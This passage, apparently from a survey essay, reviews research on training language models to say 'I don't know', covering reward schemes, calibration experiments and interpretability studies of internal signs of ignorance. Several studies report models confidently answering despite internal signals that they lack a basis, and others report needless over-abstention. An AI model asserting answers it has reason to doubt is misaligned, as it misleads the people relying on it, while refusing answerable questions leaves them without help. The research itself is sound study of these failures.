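*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how reasoning training affects abstention, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer. It compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from (Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, respectively). The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects of their extra training. When the researchers let s1.1 reason at greater length, its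 accuracy rose but its abstention stayed level or fell. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. If the reasoning reflects the model's internal state, these answers are unsupported assertions.

The questions differ from those that Socrates put to the politician. One gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but omits the dog's weight. Nobody could answer that, so a model that does has overlooked missing information in the question rather than a gap in its own knowledge. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, each comparison is between versions of the same underlying model, so the results are fairly good evidence that this kind of training reduces abstention.

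### Teaching the sentence by example

The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning on examples of the desired reply. R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, is the early method that later researchers most often build on. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues used an easily understood version. They asked the model questions with known answers, then built a training set that kept the correct answer where the model was right and replaced it with "I don't know" where the model was wrong. Fine-tuning on this set makes the model more likely to say "I don't know" to the questions it had answered wrongly.

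The marking records only whether an answer was wrong. A model that says "Sydney" with 97% probability and one that picks 1861 from a spread of years get the same correction, so the method does not distinguish double ignorance from an unsupported assertion. It also mislabels some questions. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and the training then teaches it to keep answering. A model that has the answer but stumbles over the wording learns to say that it does not know, which is one cause of over-abstention.

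Preference training works on pairs of replies. For a question the model gets wrong, the developer marks "I do not know" as better than the wrong answer, and for a question it gets right, marks the right answer as better than "I do not know". In direct preference optimisation, a common form of this training, the error for a pair is

−log σ(β[log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

where *a* is the better reply and *b* the worse one, π is the probability the model now gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. The error falls as the model shifts probability from *b* to *a*. Supervised tuning only shows the model what to write, whereas a pair also shows it which reply to avoid.

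Some evidence on these two stages comes from Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that supervised tuning and preference training both tended to raise abstention, although this was not the main aim of either. On questions with missing context, such as the one about the dog, abstention instead fell sharply during supervised tuning. The last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, lowered abstention.

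A developer can also give abstention its own token. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds an extra token to the model's vocabulary. The token ends the reply at once and triggers a fallback, such as passing the question to someone else. The model can produce it at any point, even partway through its working, and receives a fixed reward for doing so. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model cannot apply to this token, because the original model gave it no probability, so the method computes the penalty over the ordinary tokens only. Using a single token makes it clear whether a reply counts as abstaining. With a suitable fallback, the result would also resemble the deference of Alcibiades, who leaves the steering to the helmsman, though the developer would have built the deference into the system.

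### A separate reward for abstaining

Most recent methods use reinforcement learning with three possible scores instead of two. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model writes several replies to the same question, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely.

Suppose a model writes four replies to a question, two wrong and two "I do not know". Right-or-wrong scoring gives all four the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-way reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The average is then −0.5, so each abstention is half a point above average and each wrong answer half a point below. If instead two replies are right, one abstains and one is wrong, the average is 0.25 and the abstention falls below it. The three-way reward therefore encourages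 abstention on questions the model never gets right and discourages it on questions the model often gets right. In the *TruthRL* experiments, right-or-wrong scoring soon reduced abstention to almost nothing, while the three-way reward preserved it.

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on the sizes of the rewards. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one −c and an abstention r, and let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is right. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)c on average, and it pays when

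p − (1 − p)c > r

p(1 + c) > r + c

p > (r + c)/(1 + c)

Ordinary grading sets c = 0 and r = 0, so the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. With c = 1 and r = 0, the threshold is 1/2. Keeping c = 1 and adding a small reward for abstaining, r = 0.2, raises it to 1.2/2, or 0.6.

Several published schemes are special cases of this formula. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) keeps r at 0 and varies the penalty, so the threshold is c/(1 + c). It suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where the model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each benchmark question, so that a model can guess when unsure in an exam but abstain elsewhere. A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 0.75, and so does a reward of 0.75 for abstaining with no penalty for errors.

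### What the threshold leaves open

In the formula, *p* is the actual chance of being right, but a model has at most an estimate of *p*, which the formula does not improve. If a model has 90% confidence in a false answer and c = 1, it will expect answering to score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, far more than either 0 or 0.2 for abstaining, so it will answer and lose a point. To prevent this, a developer would have to raise the threshold above 0.9, which requires a penalty of more than 9 when r = 0. The model would then also withhold every other answer in which it has 90% confidence, and nine in ten of those are right if the model is well calibrated.

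Reinforcement learning grades the model's answers instead of relying on the model's own estimate, so it can make a wrong answer less likely. But it does this by comparing replies to the same question. If the model answers "Sydney" eight times out of eight, each reply gets −1, the average is −1, and no reply scores above or below it. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that a harsher penalty doesn't help in such a group, because it lowers every reward by the same amount. The model has to produce "I do not know" at least once before training can reinforce it. So the errors a model makes most consistently, including those of double ignorance, are the hardest for this method to correct, even when they occur in the training questions. Supervised tuning avoids this difficulty because the developer supplies the sentence "I do not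 know."

The method can also fail in the opposite direction. Early in training, a weak model often produces groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. *KARL* (2026) shows that abstaining is reinforced in every such group if it earns even slightly more than a wrong answer. If most groups are like this, the model may learn to abstain on every question. All its replies then earn the same reward, so learning stops permanently. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents its results on such failures as a caveat to the proposal to penalise errors, because training may never reach the optimum even if the reward has the right one.

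One response is to vary the reward for abstaining by question. *TIAR* (2026) estimates how often the model's attempts at a question are right, then sets the value of abstaining to the expected loss it avoids minus the expected gain it gives up. With rewards of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, this value is 0 if half the attempts are right and positive if fewer are. The estimate comes from the model's graded attempts, so it is available during training but not when a user asks a new question.

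### An experiment with the abstention reward

Jha and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, on about 8,000 questions, with eight replies to each. The questions came from MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, to which they added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option. They instructed the models to answer only if certain. The table shows the results for models trained without a supervised stage first. The thresholds follow from the formula above, with c = 1.

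| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The first row matches the formula. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so at a threshold of 0.25 abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing, and neither model abstained. Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards, from about −0.25 to 0.3, reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. That describes Qwen fairly well, but Granite's accuracy fell from 46% to zero over the same range.

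A model that abstained at random would also make fewer errors, so a drop in errors does not show that a model abstains in the right places. If it abstains on the questions it would get wrong, the answers it still gives should be right more often. Before training, with the fifth option available, Qwen abstained on 7% of questions and was right on about 71% of the rest. After training with a reward of 0.3, it was right on 82% of the questions it answered, so it had become better at choosing which ones to answer. With a reward of 0, it was right on only 67%, no better than before training. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the contrast between the two settings suggests that a model can learn to abstain more often without learning which questions to abstain on.

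The researchers also tried a supervised stage before the reinforcement learning. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know", which can teach a model to say the sentence but not when to say it. Granite then abstained on 21% of the medical questions at a reward of −0.25, and was right on 49% of those it answered, about the same as without this stage. Evidently, the later rewards had not taught the model to say "I don't know" specifically when it didn't know the answer.

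On open-ended mathematics problems, the supervised stage made more of a difference. Without it, Granite never abstained after training, because it almost never wrote "I don't know" on its own, so the procedure had nothing to reinforce. With the random version and a reward of −0.5, it abstained on 39% of the problems and was right on 57% of the rest, compared with 46% before any training. With the version modelled on R-Tuning, which uses the model's actual errors, it abstained on 44% and was right on only 39% of the rest.

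This result is surprising because only the second version contains any information about what the model knows. Jha and colleagues suspect that the supervised stage contained too many abstentions, about 60% of its answers, and that the model never recovered. This explanation fits the mathematics results but not the medical ones, where the same method left Granite abstaining on only 4% to 8% of questions at every reward they tried.

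### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how likely it is to be right. A user or a program can then treat any answer below a chosen confidence as "I do not know", and can change the cut-off without retraining the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with the reward

R = k − (q − k)²

where *k* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the confidence the model states, between 0 and 1. The second term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts.

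Under this reward, a model does best to give its most probable answer and state its true chance of being right. For an answer with chance *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals *p*. The average Brier penalty is then p(1 − p), so the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² grows with *p*, the model can't gain by giving an answer it knows to be wrong, even though stating zero confidence in it would be a perfect forecast. A logarithmic penalty would not guarantee this. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would receive about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive 0.

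Unlike the three-way reward, this reward treats the Socratic conditions differently, because it penalizes a wrong answer more when the model states higher confidence. A model that answers "1861" with 10% confidence loses 0.01 if it is wrong, while one that wrongly answers "Sydney" with 97% confidence loses 0.94. Training also doesn't stall when all eight replies give the same wrong answer, provided that their stated confidences vary, because the less confident replies earn more. This primarily reinforces stating a lower confidence, and it may or may not change anything deeper in the model.

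Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. A copy trained with right-or-wrong rewards answered 63.0% of questions correctly, and a copy trained with the new reward answered 62.1% correctly, so the extra term barely reduced accuracy. The first copy's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.50), and it differed from the copy's actual accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points (the expected calibration error). The second copy had an AUROC of 0.69 and a calibration error of 3 points.

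The model's calibration is excellent, but it is only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. It has learned how often it is right across broad groups of questions much better than it has learned which answers are wrong. The first copy's token probabilities for its answers separated right and wrong answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72, although they were 36 points away from its accuracy when treated as confidence. So after ordinary training, the model's output already contained some of the relevant information, which its stated confidence did not reflect.

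### What carries over to new questions

All of these methods correct a model on questions whose answers the developer knows. The developer could supply those answers directly, so the training is useful only if the model learns a cue that also predicts its errors on other questions. It may learn the wrong cue. For example, a model that learns to abstain on every question about a minor poet will do well on a test full of minor poets, regardless of what it knows about them.

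Damani and colleagues tested the models trained on HotpotQA on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Right-or-wrong training had made calibration on these datasets worse, with an average gap of 46 points compared with 40 in the untrained model. The confidence reward reduced the gap to 21 points, but calibration was still much worse than on HotpotQA. The model's ability to rank answers was almost as good as on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.68. Damani and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning about uncertainty in words, or having one model both answer and rate its answers, may help the skill transfer.

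The results for abstention itself are weaker. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 504 TriviaQA questions, each with an instruction stating the required threshold, and tested it on new questions at two thresholds not used in training, 0.65 and 0.85. Before this training, the model answered 79% of the new TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong. Four versions of the reinforcement learning reduced the share it answered to between 28% and 46%, and the share of those answers that were wrong to between 22% and 31%. The models became more cautious but hardly responded to the threshold. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by about two percentage points, and by about as much in a version whose reward ignored the stated threshold. Which versions did better also changed from one training run to another, so the experiment does not show which design is best.

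The same researchers got better results by leaving the answering model unchanged and training a separate copy to judge its answers. Given a question and a proposed answer, the copy estimates the chance that the answer is right, and the system replies "I do not know" if the estimate is below the threshold. Compared with using the original model's own judgement of its answers, adjusted for calibration, this raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5%. Training took under two hours, compared with almost 24 for the twelve runs of reinforcement learning. The answering model still answers as before and does not learn to recognise what it does not know, because only the copy is trained.

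Neither approach did well on Natural Questions, a collection of search-engine queries that was not used in training. The reinforcement-learning versions answered between 10% and 23% of the questions and got about half of those wrong. With the separate judge, 43% of the answers were wrong. To do better than always abstaining, a system needs an error rate below 35% at a threshold of 0.65 and below 15% at a threshold of 0.85. On average, none of the systems met these limits. Part of the shortfall comes from strict marking, which rejected some valid answers, but correcting the cases that a human reviewer checked did not bring the judge's score above zero. The judge still ranked answers better than the original model did (AUROC of 0.79 versus 0.65). Its estimates of the chance that an answer was right were too high on Natural Questions because the researchers had calibrated them on TriviaQA.

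## Does a model carry a sign of its ignorance before it answers?

Abstention training can carry over to new questions only if the model's hidden states differ between questions it can answer and questions it cannot. If they were the same whether or not the model had learned a poet's birth year, no reward could teach it which poets to abstain on. If they do differ, a model that has not learned the year but writes "1861" anyway is making an unsupported assertion. Researchers have found several such differences, but it is less clear whether they reflect the model's own ignorance or some property of the question.

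### Familiar and unfamiliar names

The best-known evidence concerns names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the names in between. They then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to rewrite a hidden state *x* as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands:

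x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ

Here *b* is a constant, each direction dⱼ is a "feature", and aⱼ is its activation, which is zero for nearly all features on any given text. Researchers like this form because a single feature often corresponds to one thing a person can recognise.

For all four kinds of name, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The features that separated the two most clearly were in the middle layers. The leading known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the leading unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

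To test whether these features affect what a model writes, Ferrando and colleagues used steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state. With the unknown-name feature added, the chat version of the smaller model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also said it did not know about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature made it invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss, though on average this feature reduced refusals only slightly. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any fine-tuning. So the model probably already distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names, and fine-tuning taught it to say "I do not know" about the unfamiliar ones.

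The steering added a vector about twice as large as the hidden state. A push of that size might change a model's behaviour even if the model normally makes little use of the feature. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) raises this question about the same two features. A second experiment is less open to the objection because the researchers removed a direction instead of adding one. They altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply.

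They also found that the features affect some attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another. The affected heads retrieve facts from the last token of a name. They attended less to unknown names, and adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known ones. Yet when asked directly whether it was sure it knew an unknown player or film, the model still leaned towards "yes".

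### Declining by default

Anthropic's researchers described a fuller mechanism in March 2025 in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing which features raise or lower the activation of others on a given prompt. The model completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

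In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. A familiar name switches them off. Features for Michael Jordan activate a group of "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". Batkin's name doesn't activate the "known answer" features, so the "can't answer" group stays active. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features artificially, the model assigned Batkin a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. If this account is right, the model declines mainly because nothing familiar has switched off the default. That is closer to what Socrates says after leaving the politician, that he does not think he knows, than to the slogan that he knows he does not know.

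The mechanism can also fail. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active on the Karpathy question, and when the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, the model declined to answer that question too. The features had evidently responded to Karpathy's name rather than to any knowledge of his papers. The craftsmen in the *Apology* made a similar mistake when they assumed that skill in their own trade made them wise in other matters.

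The researchers acknowledge that this account is incomplete. They had to push the features far beyond their usual activation to get interesting effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

Other work supports the distinction between recognising a name and knowing facts about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names. Measures of how activation spreads across the model separated famous names from real but obscure ones almost perfectly before the model began to answer, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. Among famous names, the same measures were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones than the model's uncertainty about its first token. A trained probe did better, with an AUROC of 0.93.

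The kind of fact also matters. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked models about invented subjects, using 15 relations. The models made up answers more often when the relation was close to linear, meaning that a single fixed operation turns the model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. Such an operation could produce a plausible answer for any name, which might explain the result, but the study did not test this directly.

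The sign can appear even when a model is not ignorant. According to an August 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, "I don't know" features become more active when Claude plays a child, although Claude has the answer.

### The margin between answering and abstaining

If a model has such signs, something must explain why it answers anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the explanation at the moment just before the first token of the reply. They listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. For a question *x*, they defined the margin

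Δ(x) = z(c) − z(a)

where z(c) is the score of the highest-scoring answering token and z(a) that of the highest-scoring abstaining token. If the best answering token scores 14 and "Unfortunately" scores 11.5, the margin is 2.5 and the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in its full reply in 97.6% of cases.

They computed it for ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are about things like unsolved problems and future events. Those in SQuAD 2.0 look plausible, but the accompanying passage doesn't answer them. MuSiQue's questions require facts from several documents, and the unanswerable ones are missing one of those documents.

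The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. Yet the models leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with 11% for the best model and 41% for the worst.

To find out which parts of a model produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues split it into a sum:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + Σₖ vₖ(x)

where vₖ is the contribution of component *k*, either an attention head or one of the blocks that process each token separately, and κ collects what is left over. They gave each candidate component a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the fitting twice, once with a pressure pushing every gate open and once with a pressure pushing every gate shut. A component that does not matter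 to the choice follows the pressure both times. If a gate stays open against the pressure to close, the component counts as promoting answers. If it stays shut against the pressure to open, the component counts as promoting abstention. Typically about 5% of a model's components passed one of these tests, and they make up the circuit of the title.

In all ten models, the answer-promoting components outnumbered the others over the first 60% of the layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the tendency to answer builds up early and that later correction is often too weak to reverse it. When they amplified the abstention-promoting components up to threefold, the share of unanswerable questions that models leaned towards answering fell from 30% to 20%, but needless abstentions rose from 32% to about 42%. Even amplifying these components a thousandfold did not eliminate the unsupported answers,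 whereas strongly amplifying the answer-promoting components nearly eliminated needless abstention.

The names of the two groups are somewhat misleading. The gating procedure sorts components by whether they contribute more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, so a component that pushes towards answering everywhere, but harder on unanswerable questions, counts as "abstention-promoting". When the researchers switched off the "answer-promoting" components, the models answered more, with about 32% of all decisions flipping from abstaining to answering and only 3% flipping the other way. These components evidently help the model tell the two kinds of question apart, so describing the process as an early push and a late brake is too simple.

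The researchers next trained a small network to decide whether to answer, using the contributions of the circuit's components as its input. On the test questions it was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin. A network trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin, so the gain depends on the circuit. The circuit-based network was also more accurate, by an average of about 7 percentage points, on two benchmarks it had not seen in training.

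Most of the improvement came from fewer needless abstentions, which the policy reduced from 32% to 13% of answerable questions. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, so the overall accuracy implies that the share of unanswerable questions the model answered fell only from about 30% to 25%.

### A failure of control

Nguyen and colleagues call an answer of this kind a failure of control and not of knowledge. They reason that the margin is computed entirely from the model's last hidden state, so if the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions, the hidden state must contain information about the difference. The error therefore lies in how the model used that information.

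On this reading, such an answer is an unsupported assertion rather than double ignorance, because the model's internal state signals that the answer lacks a basis.

The argument works better for the whole set of questions than for any single answer. An AUROC of 0.811 means that the margin puts about one in five pairs of questions in the wrong order. The 27% are, by definition, the cases that the margin misclassified. The trained policy still answered about a quarter of the unanswerable questions. A stricter threshold would catch more of these questions but also cause more needless abstentions. Some of the answers are surely unsupported assertions, but for others there may have been no sign of ignorance to detect.

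More direct evidence about individual answers comes from models that write out their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on mathematics problems that lacked necessary information or had other faults, with instructions to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models did so on only 17% to 54% of the problems. Otherwise they either made up what was missing and solved the problem, or reasoned in circles until they reached the length limit. One problem used the symbol ⊗ without defining it. A model wrote that the problem might lack sufficient information, then kept guessing what the symbol could mean.

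The researchers interrupted the reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had gone in circles, it gave a correct "I don't know" at one of these points. It could often explain what was wrong with the problem too, though the researchers told it that the problem was unanswerable when they asked for the explanation. As independent evidence, most probes on the hidden states distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

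If these models err knowingly, they are a counterexample to the argument in *Alcibiades 1* that all mistakes in action come from people who wrongly think they know. But the recognition may have been faint. When interrupted, models that went on to fail answered "I don't know" less often and less confidently than models that went on to abstain. Liu and colleagues therefore monitored the reasoning with a probe and, when the probe detected an unsolvable problem, intervened to encourage abstention. The weakest model's abstention rate rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only one percentage point.

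### Questions nobody can answer and facts a model lacks

A sign that marks questions with no answer need not mark questions whose answers the model lacks. Nobody can work out a sum that uses an undefined operation, but a minor poet's birth year may well be in an archive even if the model never learned it. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly leave wrong answers to answerable questions out of their study. Their benchmarks also contain doubtful cases. One KUQ question is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The benchmark labels it unanswerable, so "Yes" counted as wrong, though many readers would accept that answer.

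Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested directly whether the two signs are the same. He gave five models questions from SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes ordinary factual questions with questions that have no definite answer, and sorted the questions into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and the unanswerable ones. He then compared two signals, the confidence implied by the answer's token probabilities and the output of a probe trained to detect answerability in the hidden state before the answer. The table gives the smallest model's average for each signal, on a common scale.

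| Question | Confidence in the answer | Answerability probe |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, model right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, model wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

The probe barely distinguishes the questions the model got wrong from those it got right. This might have been an effect of the training labels, which put both in the same class, so Wagner trained another probe without the wrongly answered questions. It still placed them 71% to 85% of the way from the unanswerable questions to the correctly answered ones, depending on the model. So the sign of an unanswerable question is largely absent when a question has an answer but the model doesn't know it. We therefore can't infer much from the results on unanswerable questions about how often a wrong birth year is an unsupported assertion.

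The sign that a question is unanswerable also comes partly from its wording. On SelfAware, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, but a simple classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87. Wagner repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from an internet forum, some of which rest on a false assumption. There the classifier based on words alone reached 0.59 and the probes 0.69 to 0.73. The confidence of the answers was close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.58.

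Even this moderate signal was better than what a model could produce on request. When told to point out false assumptions, Llama-3.1-8B challenged 74% of them but also objected to 57% of the sound questions, in one case stating that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. When Wagner used the probe to choose which questions received the instruction, the model challenged 42% of the false assumptions and objected to 14% of the sound questions.

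A different sign matters for the missing birth year, one that predicts whether the model will get an answerable question wrong. Wagner also found this kind of sign. It was weak in his two smallest models (AUROC about 0.6) and stronger in the other three (0.80 to 0.88), though he had few correct answers to test it on. Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found a single feature that predicted errors about films, cities and songs with an AUROC of 0.73, excluding questions the model declined. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown facts.

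A probe of this kind may detect how hard a question is more than the state of a particular model. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 2's hidden states to predict whether it would hallucinate, and was right on about 83% of question-answering items. The hidden states of another model, Mistral, predicted Llama 2's hallucinations almost as well, with 81% accuracy. The predictor also transferred poorly between tasks, and was right only 37.5% of the time when it was trained on translation and applied to question answering.

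Wagner tried to isolate a model's own ignorance with questions that differ only in the name, such as the capital of a prominent country and the capital of the Comoros. Features in the smallest Gemma model separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for answer confidence. But he sorted the countries by prominence and did not check whether the model could name their capitals. Since a model may well know the capital of a country it has rarely read about, the result shows again that models register familiarity.

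Models' behaviour gives some reason to connect questions nobody can answer with facts a model lacks. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 concepts that do not exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry", keeping only those absent from a huge collection of text. Six widely used models failed to abstain 16% of the time when asked whether such a concept exists, but 33% when asked what it means. The gap was wider for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with little reasoning, at 4% and 55% for invented terms. A model that denies a term exists and then defines it evidently fails to use information it has, much as Nguyen and colleagues describe.

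Jung and Gonen also compared how often models abstained on invented, rare and common concepts. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, abstention rates for invented and rare concepts correlated at 0.755, compared with 0.322 for invented and common ones. How often a model abstains on invented concepts is therefore a fair guide to how often it abstains on rare ones. This does not establish that the same internal sign leads to abstention in both cases. Abstention on invented concepts is also a poorer guide to mistakes about familiar subjects, some of which look like correct recall inside the model.

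## Does abstention training reach the errors a model is convinced of?

A model can learn to abstain when asked for the birth year of an obscure poet because its hidden states differ for familiar and unfamiliar names. Training has less signal to use when the model is wrong about a famous person, because the model recognises the name and may give the wrong answer a high probability. It can learn to abstain on these errors only if something in its hidden states distinguishes them from correct answers.

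### Errors that depend on the name

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted errors by how much they depend on the person in the question. In their examples, a model with no information about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", a plausible city that has nothing to do with her. A model may complete the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu", because Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training text. They call "Portland" an unassociated hallucination and "Chicago" an associated one.

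The same association can also produce true sentences, but the paper's example of one is false. It treats "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as correct. Obama taught law in Chicago, but he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The experiments used facts that are easier to check. The researchers took 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database, each giving a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They had two base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, complete sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is". To find out how much each answer depended on the person, they blocked attention from the tokens of the name, so that later positions in the text could no longer draw on them. They then compared the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the block, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

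JS = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ), with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

Here pᵢ is the probability of token *i* before the block and qᵢ is its probability afterwards. The divergence is 0 if the block changes nothing, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. It will be large if the model has used the name, and small if the model offers the same common first names for anybody's father.

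The cut-off was the average divergence for the answers the model got right. Wrong answers above it counted as associated errors, and the rest as unassociated. For Llama this gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, and the numbers for Mistral were similar. The cut-off is strict, because some correct answers necessarily fall below their own average. The unassociated group therefore probably includes errors that depend on the name as much as many correct answers do.

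### Why associated errors resemble correct recall

Earlier research found that a model recalls a fact in three steps. The early layers build up information about the person at the position of the name, attention in the middle layers carries it to the end of the prompt, and the upper layers pick out the attribute the prompt asks for. Cheang and colleagues interfered with each step in turn. This changed the model's output about as much for associated errors as for correct answers, and much less for unassociated errors. The result for attention follows from how they sorted the errors. They regard the results for the other two steps as independent evidence, although an answer that depends on reading the name will also depend on the information stored at the name's position.

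Other measurements show the resemblance more directly. In layers 10 to 15 of Llama, the hidden states at the name are about 5% smaller in magnitude for unassociated errors than for correct answers, while those for associated errors are about the same size as for correct answers. By layer 25, the hidden states at the end of the prompt have an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but about 0.5 among unassociated errors (1 would mean that they all point in the same direction). In an unassociated error, little information about the person has reached the end of the prompt, so the states there mostly reflect the wording that all the prompts share. A probe or further training can pick up this common pattern.

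The popularity of the subject accounts for part of the difference. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular people, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors are therefore most common on the subjects where the model is most often right.

The researchers then trained probes to detect each kind of error, using 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 new examples of each. On Llama, the probes separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, depending on which internal signal they used, but managed only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated errors. Using the answer's probability gave an AUROC of 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49, no better than chance, for associated ones. The gap was similar on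 Mistral, where the best probe scored 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated ones.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. This holds for most of the signal, but with an AUROC of 0.69, the states may still contain a faint sign of falsehood for some associated errors.

### What the model learned to decline

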